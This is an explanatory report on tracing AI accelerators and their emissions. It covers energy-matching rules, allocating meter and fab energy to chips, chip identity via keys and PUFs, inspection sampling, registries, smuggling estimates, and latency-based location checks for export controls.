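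In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked the working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of one. The Protocol plans to merge its corporate standards with ISO's, consult on the combined text in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). The working group planned to meet in September 2026 to reconcile the comments, but Mohin could not say whether a separate Scope 2 draft would follow. Until the new standard takes effect, the 2015 guidance applies. Under that guidance, companies should match certificates "as close as possible" in time to their consumption, which in practice permits annual matching.

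The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis. It will still require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Those companies would have to collect hourly data even if they keep making annual claims.

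These are voluntary schemes, but the European Union has legal requirements. A 2024 regulation requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year how much energy they use and how much of it they cover with guarantees of origin, power contracts or on-site generation. The public database shows only aggregated results, so a customer can't look up the building that houses its accelerators. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document energy use. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) finds that this information is of limited help to customers estimating emissions, because it covers energy and not carbon. Neither rule requires energy figures for individual machines.

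### Whether certificates change emissions

A correctly cancelled certificate may have no effect on emissions if the wind farm it came from would have run anyway. Golden and colleagues examine this problem for AI with an economic model and a statistical study. In the model, a data-centre operator chooses between buying certificates alone, signing long-term power contracts and building generation on site, while developers decide whether to build new plants. On-site generation with storage leads to the most new capacity because it removes the developer's revenue risk, while certificates sold separately from the power lead to essentially none. The emissions come from what Golden and colleagues call a timing wedge, the gap between the hours when the credited power is generated and the hours when the data centre uses power.

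The statistical study compared areas near data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large AI models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2. Because the releases happened at different times, the study could separate the effect of AI from general grid trends. Near the data centres it found more fossil generation, 0.5 to 1 additional outages a year, and wholesale prices up to 25 percent higher in the worst-affected zone of PJM, a large grid region in the eastern United States. The paper gives the rise in fossil generation as hundreds of gigawatt-hours in one passage and terawatt-hours in another. It also compares the rise to the annual use of 45,000 households, which at about 10 megawatt-hours each is about 450 gigawatt-hours and fits the smaller figure.

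These results measure the effect of AI demand on the grid. The study did not compare data centres that bought certificates with those that didn't, so the conclusion that certificates add almost no capacity rests on the model. The release dates are also an imperfect guide to when and where the computing happened, since the team could verify training information for only four AI models. The finding closest to a test of procurement is that the effect on power quality reversed at data centres with their own generation.

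Using simulations of whole power systems, *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (2024) finds that hourly matching lowers emissions across the grid, and that its advantage over annual matching grows as grids become cleaner. This makes sense, because on a grid that already has plenty of solar power at noon, another solar farm mostly displaces other solar power. The study treated all participating buyers as a single entity, which probably makes coordination look easier than it would be.

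Research on hydrogen plants, which can also use large amounts of electricity around the clock, gives similar results. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) reviews several simulations. In one, by Ricks and colleagues, hydrogen made with annually matched electricity caused more emissions than hydrogen made from natural gas, while hourly matching brought emissions close to zero in places with little competition for renewable power. Annual matching did better in other simulations, depending on whether the modellers assumed the renewable plants would have existed anyway. The case against annual matching therefore depends partly on whether the renewable plant is new, which a certificate could show by recording the date the plant began operating.

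### Tying kilowatt-hours to one accelerator

An energy claim about one accelerator needs an identified meter, a site, a time interval and a rule for dividing the reading, because a company's total electricity use and its list of cancelled certificates don't show what any particular accelerator used. For example, meter 7 at a site in Virginia recorded 2.0 kilowatt-hours for one server between 14:00 and 15:00 on 3 March, and the operator assigned 1.26 kilowatt-hours to accelerator 5 in proportion to its measured power.

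The meter number lets an auditor compare the claim with the utility's or operator's records. The site determines the grid region, and therefore which generators count as local. The interval lets the auditor compare the machine's use with certified generation in the same hour. The rule for dividing the reading lets the auditor recalculate every machine's share and check whether the shares add up to 2.0.

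The rule for dividing a meter reading is a convention, because machines that share a meter also share equipment. Suppose the server in the example has eight H100s, and one works at its full 700 watts for an hour while the other seven idle at 59 watts each, the idle figure in *Measured from the feed*. The eight accelerators use 1.11 of the 2.0 kilowatt-hours on the meter, and fans, processors and power losses account for the other 0.89. Dividing the reading equally gives the busy accelerator 0.25 kilowatt-hours, while dividing it in proportion to each accelerator's own use gives it 1.26. An operator could also assign it all 2.0, because the server was switched on only for that job. All three rules account for the whole reading, and no measurement could show which is correct, since the fans cool everything in the server.

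An accelerator with a device key could sign its own power readings, which would make the second rule easier to audit, but it can't measure the power used by the fans. Shared equipment can use more power than the chip. Schneider and colleagues measured an average draw of 66 watts for a TPU v5e, while its eight-chip machine drew 1,171 watts, or 146 per chip. They also applied Google's company-wide emission factors to every TPU. That is reasonable for comparing generations of chips, but it gives identical chips the same footprint even when they run on very different grids.

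A wafer spends months in a fab whose meters also record the energy used on other customers' wafers. Suppose that in one period a fab uses 1,000 megawatt-hours to make 600 wafers that need 500 steps each and 400 that need 1,000. Dividing the energy by the number of wafers gives each one 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Dividing it by the number of steps gives each simpler wafer 714 kilowatt-hours and each complex one 1,429. If a complex wafer has 60 dies and only 40 work, dividing the 1,429 among all the dies gives each 24 kilowatt-hours, while dividing it among the working dies gives each 36. Counting only the working dies is better for a certificate, because otherwise the energy used on the scrapped dies would not be assigned to any product.

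Clean power needs an allocation rule too. A data centre that covers a third of its load with clean power hour by hour could certify every accelerator at 33 percent, or it could assign all the clean power to a third of the accelerators and certify those at 100 percent for a customer willing to pay more. A verifier can only catch an operator that promises the same clean power to several customers by adding up the shares of every machine on the meter, including those whose users never asked for a certificate.

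## Whether a record can be tied to one physical chip

Every record described so far, from a smelter audit to an hourly power reading, is linked to a chip by the chip's number or key. If the chip in the rack isn't the one with that number, the certificate can be wrong even if every record is true. How strong the link needs to be depends mainly on who might break it. A number burned into the die is enough to catch an honest mix-up, such as a packager loading the wrong tray. A counterfeiter can copy a number, so the verifier needs a key to guard against one. Some hardware-security researchers want to examine the silicon itself, because a dishonest factory could put a valid key in an altered chip.

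### Audits that relied on labels

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send AI servers to China without export licences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

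Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers to get through inspections, including at a warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas, with transferred serial-number stickers attached, for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce after the real servers had left.

One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges. The company is not a defendant. The account of the inspections remains an allegation against the two people who have not pleaded guilty.

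An inspector who compares stickers with a list learns only that someone had the right stickers. A replica that doesn't work can't report a fused identifier or sign a challenge, so switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas. The inspector would have to connect to each machine directly and cut it off from any network, because otherwise the real accelerators in China could supply the answers.

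A stronger link also depends on an honest auditor, because one who wants the customer to pass can leave the machines switched off and skip any check that needs them running. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes further allegations from the indictment, including that a defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

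### What it takes to copy or move each identity

Someone can defeat an identity by copying it, so that two chips appear to be the same one, or by moving it to a different object. The table compares a label, a fused identifier, a device key and a physically unclonable function, which is a circuit that derives a fingerprint from tiny flaws in the chip.

| Link to the chip | What copying takes | What moving takes |
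|---|---|---|
| Printed label | A printer | Peeling it off |
| Fused identifier | A device that returns the same number | Mounting the die on another board |
| Device key | Extracting the secret from the chip | Mounting the die on another board, or passing the challenge to it over a network |
| Physically unclonable function | Recording the fingerprint, or extracting the key made from it | The same as for a device key |

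A fused identifier and a device key both stay with the die. If a repairer moves a genuine accelerator to another server, the accelerator keeps its identity and only the server's record becomes wrong. A label on the server's case stays with the case even if the accelerator inside is replaced.

Labels remain useful when chips are switched off, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability* describes two attempts to make them harder to copy. DUST Identity suspends tiny diamond particles in a coating, and an optical reader checks their random arrangement. Aerocyonics uses a laser to write a microscopic pattern that, the company says, X-rays or terahertz waves can read even inside a sealed package. Both descriptions come from the vendors and include no test results. A mark on a package's lid identifies only the lid, so a mark on the die is safer.

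### How manufacturing variation becomes a fingerprint

One common type of physically unclonable function (PUF) uses SRAM, a fast memory found in almost any digital chip. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in two matched halves that push against each other. When the power comes on, before any program has written to the cell, it settles at either 0 or 1. The halves are designed to be identical, but variations that the factory can't control make their transistors switch at slightly different voltages, so most cells settle at the same value every time. Geert-Jan Schrijen of Intrinsic ID, which sells the technology, told Semiconductor Engineering that the resulting pattern of zeros and ones is unique to each chip. Designs typically use 256 or 1,024 bytes of memory.

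A few cells are so evenly balanced that they settle differently from one reading to the next, and heat and age can change others. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports error rates for bits selected as the most stable in small devices. About 1 percent of these bits flipped at 25°C, 1.33 percent at 40 to 80°C, and 1.67 percent after a five-hour ageing test. An accelerator runs under heavy load for years, so its error rates could be higher.

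Errors at this level hardly matter for recognising a chip. At the highest rate, a fresh reading of 1,024 bits would differ from the stored pattern in about 17 places. A reading from an unrelated chip would differ in about 512, since two random bits agree half the time. A verifier that accepted up to 100 differences would almost never reject the right chip or accept the wrong one.

Turning the pattern into a secret key is harder, because a single wrong bit gives a completely different key. If each bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping, a 128-bit key comes out right only 0.99¹²⁸ of the time, or 28 percent. The chip therefore has to correct errors first. The 2025 paper uses a Hamming code, which can repair one wrong bit in each block. A common small version stores four bits of data in a block of seven. At a 1 percent error rate, about 7 percent of these blocks contain an error, but only 0.2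 percent contain two or more, which the code cannot repair. A 128-bit key needs 32 blocks, so about 6 percent of attempts would still fail, and the chip would have to try again or use a stronger code.

Anyone who reads all of a chip's fingerprint can program another device to return the same data, even though no factory could deliberately reproduce the physical variation behind it. Vendors often call these fingerprints impossible to clone, which is reasonable only as a description of that variation. A careful design keeps the pattern inside the chip and uses it only to derive a device key, so a thief who opens the chip while it is off finds no key stored in its fuses. The certificate, the challenge and the signature work as before, so for tracing hardware, using a key instead of a number matters much more than where the key comes from.

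### Comparing a chip with a trusted image

A valid signature doesn't show that the rest of the chip matches its design. To check that, an analyst can photograph the circuits and compare them with a trusted reference, such as the design file or a chip known to be genuine.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well a chip can be checked against its design file, using real chips from four generations of manufacturing, with feature sizes labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Nobody can rewire a finished chip, so the red team secretly changed the design files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The blue team then had to find where the chip and the file differed.

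The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, for a total of 40 among about 3.4 million cells (the small blocks that carry out logic operations). Four changes per chip made it look as if someone had added a cell where the design had only filler, and the other six made it look as if someone had replaced one type of cell with another. The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with the design.

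| Chip generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells, all on the 28-nanometre chip. They also had about 14 false alarms for each real change, a tiny share of the 3.4 million cells and few enough for a person to check in a reasonable time. They thought better images and software would improve the results, since dust alone could hide cells on the smallest chip.

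In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same images with better software, which compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. It found every replaced cell on all four chips. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65, where the software mistook bright spots for connections. Every generation also had some types of cell that look almost the same but do different things, so sharper images alone would not solve the problem. Designers could avoid the worst of these at 28 nanometres by making the chip 0.013 percent larger. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, which would make replaced cells harder to detect on AI accelerators, whose features are much smaller than those on any chip in the study.

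Size is an even bigger obstacle. Photographing an area of less than one square millimetre on the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, a die of 800 square millimetres, about the size of a large accelerator's, would occupy one microscope for about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years. Specialised microscopes could well be much faster, but smaller features also require finer images. The process also destroys the chip.

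X-rays could in principle image a chip without destroying it. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, a paper mostly by NIST researchers, made a three-dimensional image of part of a 130-nanometre chip with a laboratory instrument. A new detector cut the time from about 240 hours to just over 10, and they estimate that two hours would have been enough. However, they scanned only about 25 by 10 micrometres, and an 800-square-millimetre die has more than three million times that area. They also had to grind the sample down to a few micrometres first, which would ruin a working AI chip. Particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays can resolve details of 4 nanometres, but a customs office can't send every shipment to one. Fonseca and colleagues say the industry has "no great options" for fast, non-destructive imaging in its own laboratories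 at resolutions below 500 nanometres.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has told NIST that physical and electrical inspection against a trusted reference takes too much time and money and is "not practical for broad deployment". The association generally opposes new requirements on its members, but the imaging times support it on this point. In the same passage, it concedes that tracing chips by their records isn't a reliable way to detect tampering by a skilled and well-funded adversary. So its members can't offer good records as a substitute for inspection when the concern is a hostile factory.

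Genuine dies made from the same masks (the stencils that print the circuit) have the same layout, so a picture of a chip's circuits can show that it is the right type but not which wafer lot it came from. The verifier still needs a number or a key to find the right record.

### How many chips to check

If a test is slow or destroys the chip, the verifier can only run it on a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure processors, says destructive imaging would need a "cut-and-choose" procedure, in which the verifier destroys a random sample of chips to test them and accepts the rest if the sample passes. A supplier who can't predict the sample can't safely hide many fakes among the chips.

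Suppose a shipment contains *N* chips, *K* of them substitutes, and the verifier checks *n* chosen at random. If the test always recognises a substitute, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only genuine chips. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula, and it applies because the verifier never checks the same chip twice.

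If 100 of the 10,000 chips in a shipment are substitutes, the first chip tested is genuine with probability 9,900 ÷ 10,000. If it is, the second is genuine with probability 9,899 ÷ 9,999, and so on. Multiplying 294 of these fractions gives 0.0498, so a verifier who tests 294 chips, about 3 percent of the shipment, has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one substitute.

The number of checks depends mostly on the proportion of substitutes and hardly at all on the size of the shipment:

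| Chips in shipment | Substitutes | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 2,590 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling therefore works well against large-scale fraud but poorly against a single swapped chip. In a warehouse where half the servers were replicas, an inspector who switched on five at random would find at least one replica 97 percent of the time. The inspector must choose the servers, because the formula doesn't apply if the warehouse manager picks them.

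An unreliable test needs a larger sample. If a test detects only half the substitutes it examines, 294 checks have about a 77 percent chance of exposing one, and the verifier needs nearly 590 to get back to 95 percent. A clean result means only that the checks would probably have exposed at least one substitute if the shipment had contained 100 or more, not that the shipment is 95 percent certain to be genuine.

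Even 294 checks may be too many if each one destroys an accelerator. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sample would cost $8.8 million, excluding microscopy. A verifier could instead challenge the device keys of all 10,000 chips, open a few hundred servers to inspect the parts, and image one or two dies. One die may be enough to look for an alteration in the masks, because every chip made from those masks would have it. Imaging so few dies would reveal almost nothing about whether someone had swapped individual chips later.

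### Packages with parts from several makers

The device key in an accelerator is normally in a compute die, and the memory stacks beside it often come from another company. If the packager fits a memory stack from a different supplier than the one in the record, the key still works and the accelerator may run normally, but the certificate lists the wrong factory, materials and electricity for the memory. This error could be large, since memory causes a large share of an accelerator's production emissions.

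Each part therefore needs a link to its own record. The memory in these stacks is DRAM, which could provide that link. A DRAM cell loses its charge over time unless the chip refreshes it, and *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) explains that the time this takes varies from cell to cell. A circuit can stop refreshing some cells for a set period and use the pattern of lost bits as a fingerprint. In principle, a memory maker could record this fingerprint for each stack before shipping it, and the packager could check it on arrival.

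Proving that each part is genuine doesn't show which parts were packaged together, so the package also needs a link. Suppose a packager builds two accelerators, A and B, and accidentally swaps their memory stacks. Every part is genuine and has a correct record, but both packages have the wrong history. The packager has to sign a list of the parts in each package and tie it to the key in the compute die. If every part could identify itself electronically, the compute die could also check them all at startup and sign the list, which would reveal a later swap.

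Small errors add up across a package. If a package has ten parts and the packager identifies each correctly 99 percent of the time, the whole list is right only about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰).

Many parts, such as capacitors, have no memory or key, so they can be identified only by their place in the packager's log. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions calls this a "virtual identifier" in Semiconductor Engineering. The assembly machine records which reel a component came from and where it was placed on a particular substrate, the base of the package. According to Gerard John of the packaging company Amkor, cameras read the code on each substrate at every stage, and the factory later links that code to the one on the finished package. The tantalum in an accelerator's capacitors can be traced only through this link, which depends entirely on the packager's records.

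Inspecting the sealed package afterwards is a weak substitute. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) reports that X-ray systems on production lines have difficulty resolving the fine wiring in the interposer, and that large, dense solder bumps distort the image around them. The paper proposes designing packages that are easier to X-ray. An X-ray of such a package might show a missing or misplaced stack, but two stacks of the same design from different production lots would still look alike.

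## Whether missing, duplicated and diverted chips can be found

A certificate describes one chip, so a set of valid certificates doesn't show whether other chips are missing. If a reseller buys 500 accelerators, sells 100 of them to a banned customer and shows an auditor the other 400, all 400 certificates will be valid and all 400 device keys will answer a challenge. Randomly sampling the chips on site doesn't help either, because the sample can't include the 100 that were sold.

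A cloud company could use the same gap to claim that all its accelerators contain only tin from audited smelters, by presenting certificates only for the well-documented accelerators.

To check a claim about a whole fleet, a verifier needs a list of chips that is complete and free of duplicates. Every chip within a stated scope, such as one model sold in one year, must have exactly one entry, which it shares with no other chip. The reseller with 500 accelerators makes the list incomplete, while a smuggler who puts one serial number on several machines makes them share an entry. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee quotes a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which reported that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other equipment.

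### Balancing the books

A registry that lists every chip made can test both properties, much as an auditor tests a smelter's accounts. If *M* is the number of chips made, *I* the number installed, *S* the number in stock or in transit and *X* the number scrapped, the number unaccounted for is

*U* = *M* − (*I* + *S* + *X*)

The ledger below is invented. For one accelerator model, it shows how many reports the registry received and how many distinct chip identifiers they contained.

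| Invented ledger | Reports | Different identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Installed | 88,400 | 87,800 |
| In stock or in transit | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| Scrapped | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 2,800 | 3,400 |

The two columns differ because 600 identifiers appear in two data centres each. At most one machine in each pair can be genuine. Someone who counted only reports would conclude that 2,800 chips were missing, when the gap is at least 3,400. If the smugglers had made a copy for every missing chip, there would have been 100,000 reports and no visible gap.

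With identifiers, the registry can also look up the last recorded holder of each missing chip. If 2,900 of the 3,400 were last recorded with the same distributor, an investigator can start with that distributor. Some of the others may be in a warehouse whose owner reports late, or may have gone to a recycler without paperwork, so a chip that is unaccounted for has not necessarily been smuggled.

Chips can also be missing even when the records appear to balance. A dishonest owner could report 500 working accelerators as scrapped and then sell them. The registry should therefore treat scrapping as final, as electricity registries do with cancelled certificates, so that if a scrapped chip later responds to a challenge, the auditor knows the report was false. For chips reported as installed, an auditor can pick identifiers at random from the registry, rather than from the owners' shelves, and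 ask the owners to produce those chips.

Finding missing, duplicated and diverted chips depends on having a complete list of the chips manufactured. A public commitment to that list would stop the foundry from changing it later but would not reveal a chip that the foundry never listed. Other companies' records could help. For example, if the foundry lists 100,000 accelerators and each needs eight memory stacks, they should use 800,000 stacks. If the memory makers delivered 824,000, the extra 24,000 would be enough for 3,000 unlisted accelerators and should be investigated, although many of those stacks may have failed during packaging.

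A crude reconciliation of this kind has already revealed one of the largest known discrepancies. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, while NVIDIA's count at the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000 gap is between two totals, so it doesn't identify particular chips or show that any reached China.

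### Who would keep the list

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a chip-owner directory as part of a scheme for enforcing rules on large AI training runs. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips for evidence of what they had been computing. The directory would tell inspectors who owns which chips, so that an owner couldn't do forbidden work on chips they didn't know about. A compute certificate also needs such a directory, to ensure that the sample is drawn from all of an owner's chips.

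*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a central registry for export controls. The registry might hold each chip's identifier, its buyer and the place or country where the chip is installed. The paper mentions mobile phones as a precedent for checking devices remotely. Every handset has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a register of stolen phones.

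A stolen phone is of little use without a network, so it eventually has to transmit its identifying number. An accelerator, however, can run for years in a private data centre without any outside connection, so a chip registry would receive information about it only if the owner chose to report it. Tracking unreported chips would require either inspections or a point at which every chip must identify itself.

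### Where the figure of 450,000 smuggled chips comes from

The scale of smuggling gives some idea of how incomplete today's records are. In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted, and noted that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. In December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that NVIDIA's business had never required it to know where its chips ended up.

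*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name the source. The best match is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips for those two years and a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

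Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips is easy to confuse with an older estimate of 452,000 by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The older figure measures computing power in H100-equivalents, not the number of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed at low-precision arithmetic divided by that of an H100, so a newer B200 counts as roughly 2.5. The ChinaTalk estimate corresponds to about 378,000 physical chips, and Epoch AI's corresponds to about 663,000 H100-equivalents.

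Epoch AI works out the total in two ways and blends the results. The first starts with a dozen alleged cases from indictments and news reports, covering about 157,000 chips. The model reduces this number because some allegations may be false or overstated, then increases it because most smuggling probably goes undetected. A rough version of the calculation uses the report's central values of 80 percent for the accuracy of the allegations and 25 percent for detection:

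157,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 500,000 chips

The estimate would be nearly 1.3 million chips at a detection rate of 10 percent and 157,000 at 80 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI chose its central value partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in the case list. The model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

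The second approach multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. Much of this comes from earlier work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and called such data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's own estimate was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure, so the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

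Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that the known schemes set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI doesn't treat its sum of allegations as a minimum or a maximum, since most are unproven and some of the chips may never have arrived, but it considers it almost certain that the true total is higher.

Customs data can help check for diversion without relying on dealers or indictments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but such gaps can also have innocent causes, because an exporting country may record the next port while the importing country records where the goods were made. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and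 company registers to trace likely routes to China, including purchases by universities and shipment through Southeast Asia. Most of these methods rely on traces that smugglers happened to leave, and find diversion months or years later.

### Timing a signed reply

A location check could find a diverted chip sooner. In the most promising kind, a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, which the chip signs with its device key. The signature shows which chip replied, and the response time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark, because no signal travels faster than light.

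If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and the signal travels *v* kilometres per millisecond, the distance *D* satisfies

*D* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, and the signal has to go out and come back, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds comes from at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. In optical fibre, light covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. If the landmark is in Singapore, either limit rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, but the chip could still be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia.

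The time limit also stops someone with a replica in Singapore from relaying the challenge to the real accelerator in Shanghai, because the detour would take too long.

A fast reply can prove that a chip is nearby, but a slow one can have causes other than distance. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, networks get congested, and the chip takes time to produce the signature. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500.

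The report gives an example that uses real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way. At the speed of light in fibre, that puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out Shanghai. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. A chip within that limit could be almost anywhere in East Asia, so a regulator would want to investigate.

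The result also depends on the assumed signal speed. A smuggler with a radio or laser link could send signals faster than light travels in fibre, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum. The limit for the Tokyo chip would then rise to about 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai, roughly 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, would fall within that limit, so the honest owner in Tokyo would fail the test. Based on some experiments with real delays, IAPS suspects that more than half of all honest chips could fail under the vacuum-speed limit. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip.

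### How a smuggler could defeat the check, and what it costs

Many methods of locating a computer estimate its position from several delays, and an attacker can distort the estimate by adding delay. IAPS cites experiments in which extra delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of going undetected. A fixed time limit prevents this, because added delay can only make the chip fail the check.

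Response times are less useful for showing which side of a border a chip is on when the possible locations are close together. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 kilometres from Gdansk, in Poland, which adds only 1 millisecond to a round trip through fibre. IAPS roughly estimates that a company could rent a private fibre line between the two cities for $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which would let a chip in Russia respond almost as quickly as one in Poland. The method is better suited to detecting smuggling along China's main chip-smuggling routes through Southeast Asia, which cover much longer distances.

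An attacker could also take over the landmark or steal the chip's key. With the key, a cheap computer in Tokyo could respond in place of an accelerator in Shanghai, and the landmark would measure the distance to that computer instead of the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose to recognise each processor by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of processors, but only in small tests.

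The landmark servers themselves are cheap. IAPS estimates that several dozen at most would cover the world, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Three dozen would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, which fits IAPS's claim that the whole system would probably cost less than $1 million. IAPS calls its server prices extremely tentative. They also exclude the investigators needed to follow up each failed check, who would probably cost far more than the servers.

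CSET's 2026 study, *Tracking AI Chips*, compared timed replies with physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and methods that infer location from the surrounding network. It assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner's interview, only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and rates of diversion. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. The result depends on the ranges the researchers chose, but its consistency suggests that the difference in cost is large. CSET still recommends inspections as a follow-up, and says timed replies have serious limitations.

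One of those limitations is that a chip has to be switched on to reply. In a newer IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) notes that timed replies reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many of the alleged diversions took place. Avellar suggests using timed replies as a first check, followed by a video call or visit if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a smuggler could stage it or generate it with AI.

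A smuggled chip can also go undetected by never contacting the landmark, so location checks have the same completeness problem as certificates. They work much better with a registry, which can list the chips that should have replied but haven't. The registry would need a deadline, perhaps 90 days after delivery, because otherwise smugglers could claim that the chips were still in their boxes.

### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

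A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The department would choose the mechanism, and its options include timed replies and periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced. This is a serious weakness because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared replicas for inspections they knew were coming.

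Supporters of the bill argue that regulators currently have no good way to learn where a chip goes after its first sale, and that even an imperfect check would make smuggling riskier and more expensive. They also deny that the bill would put a remote off-switch in every chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring one.

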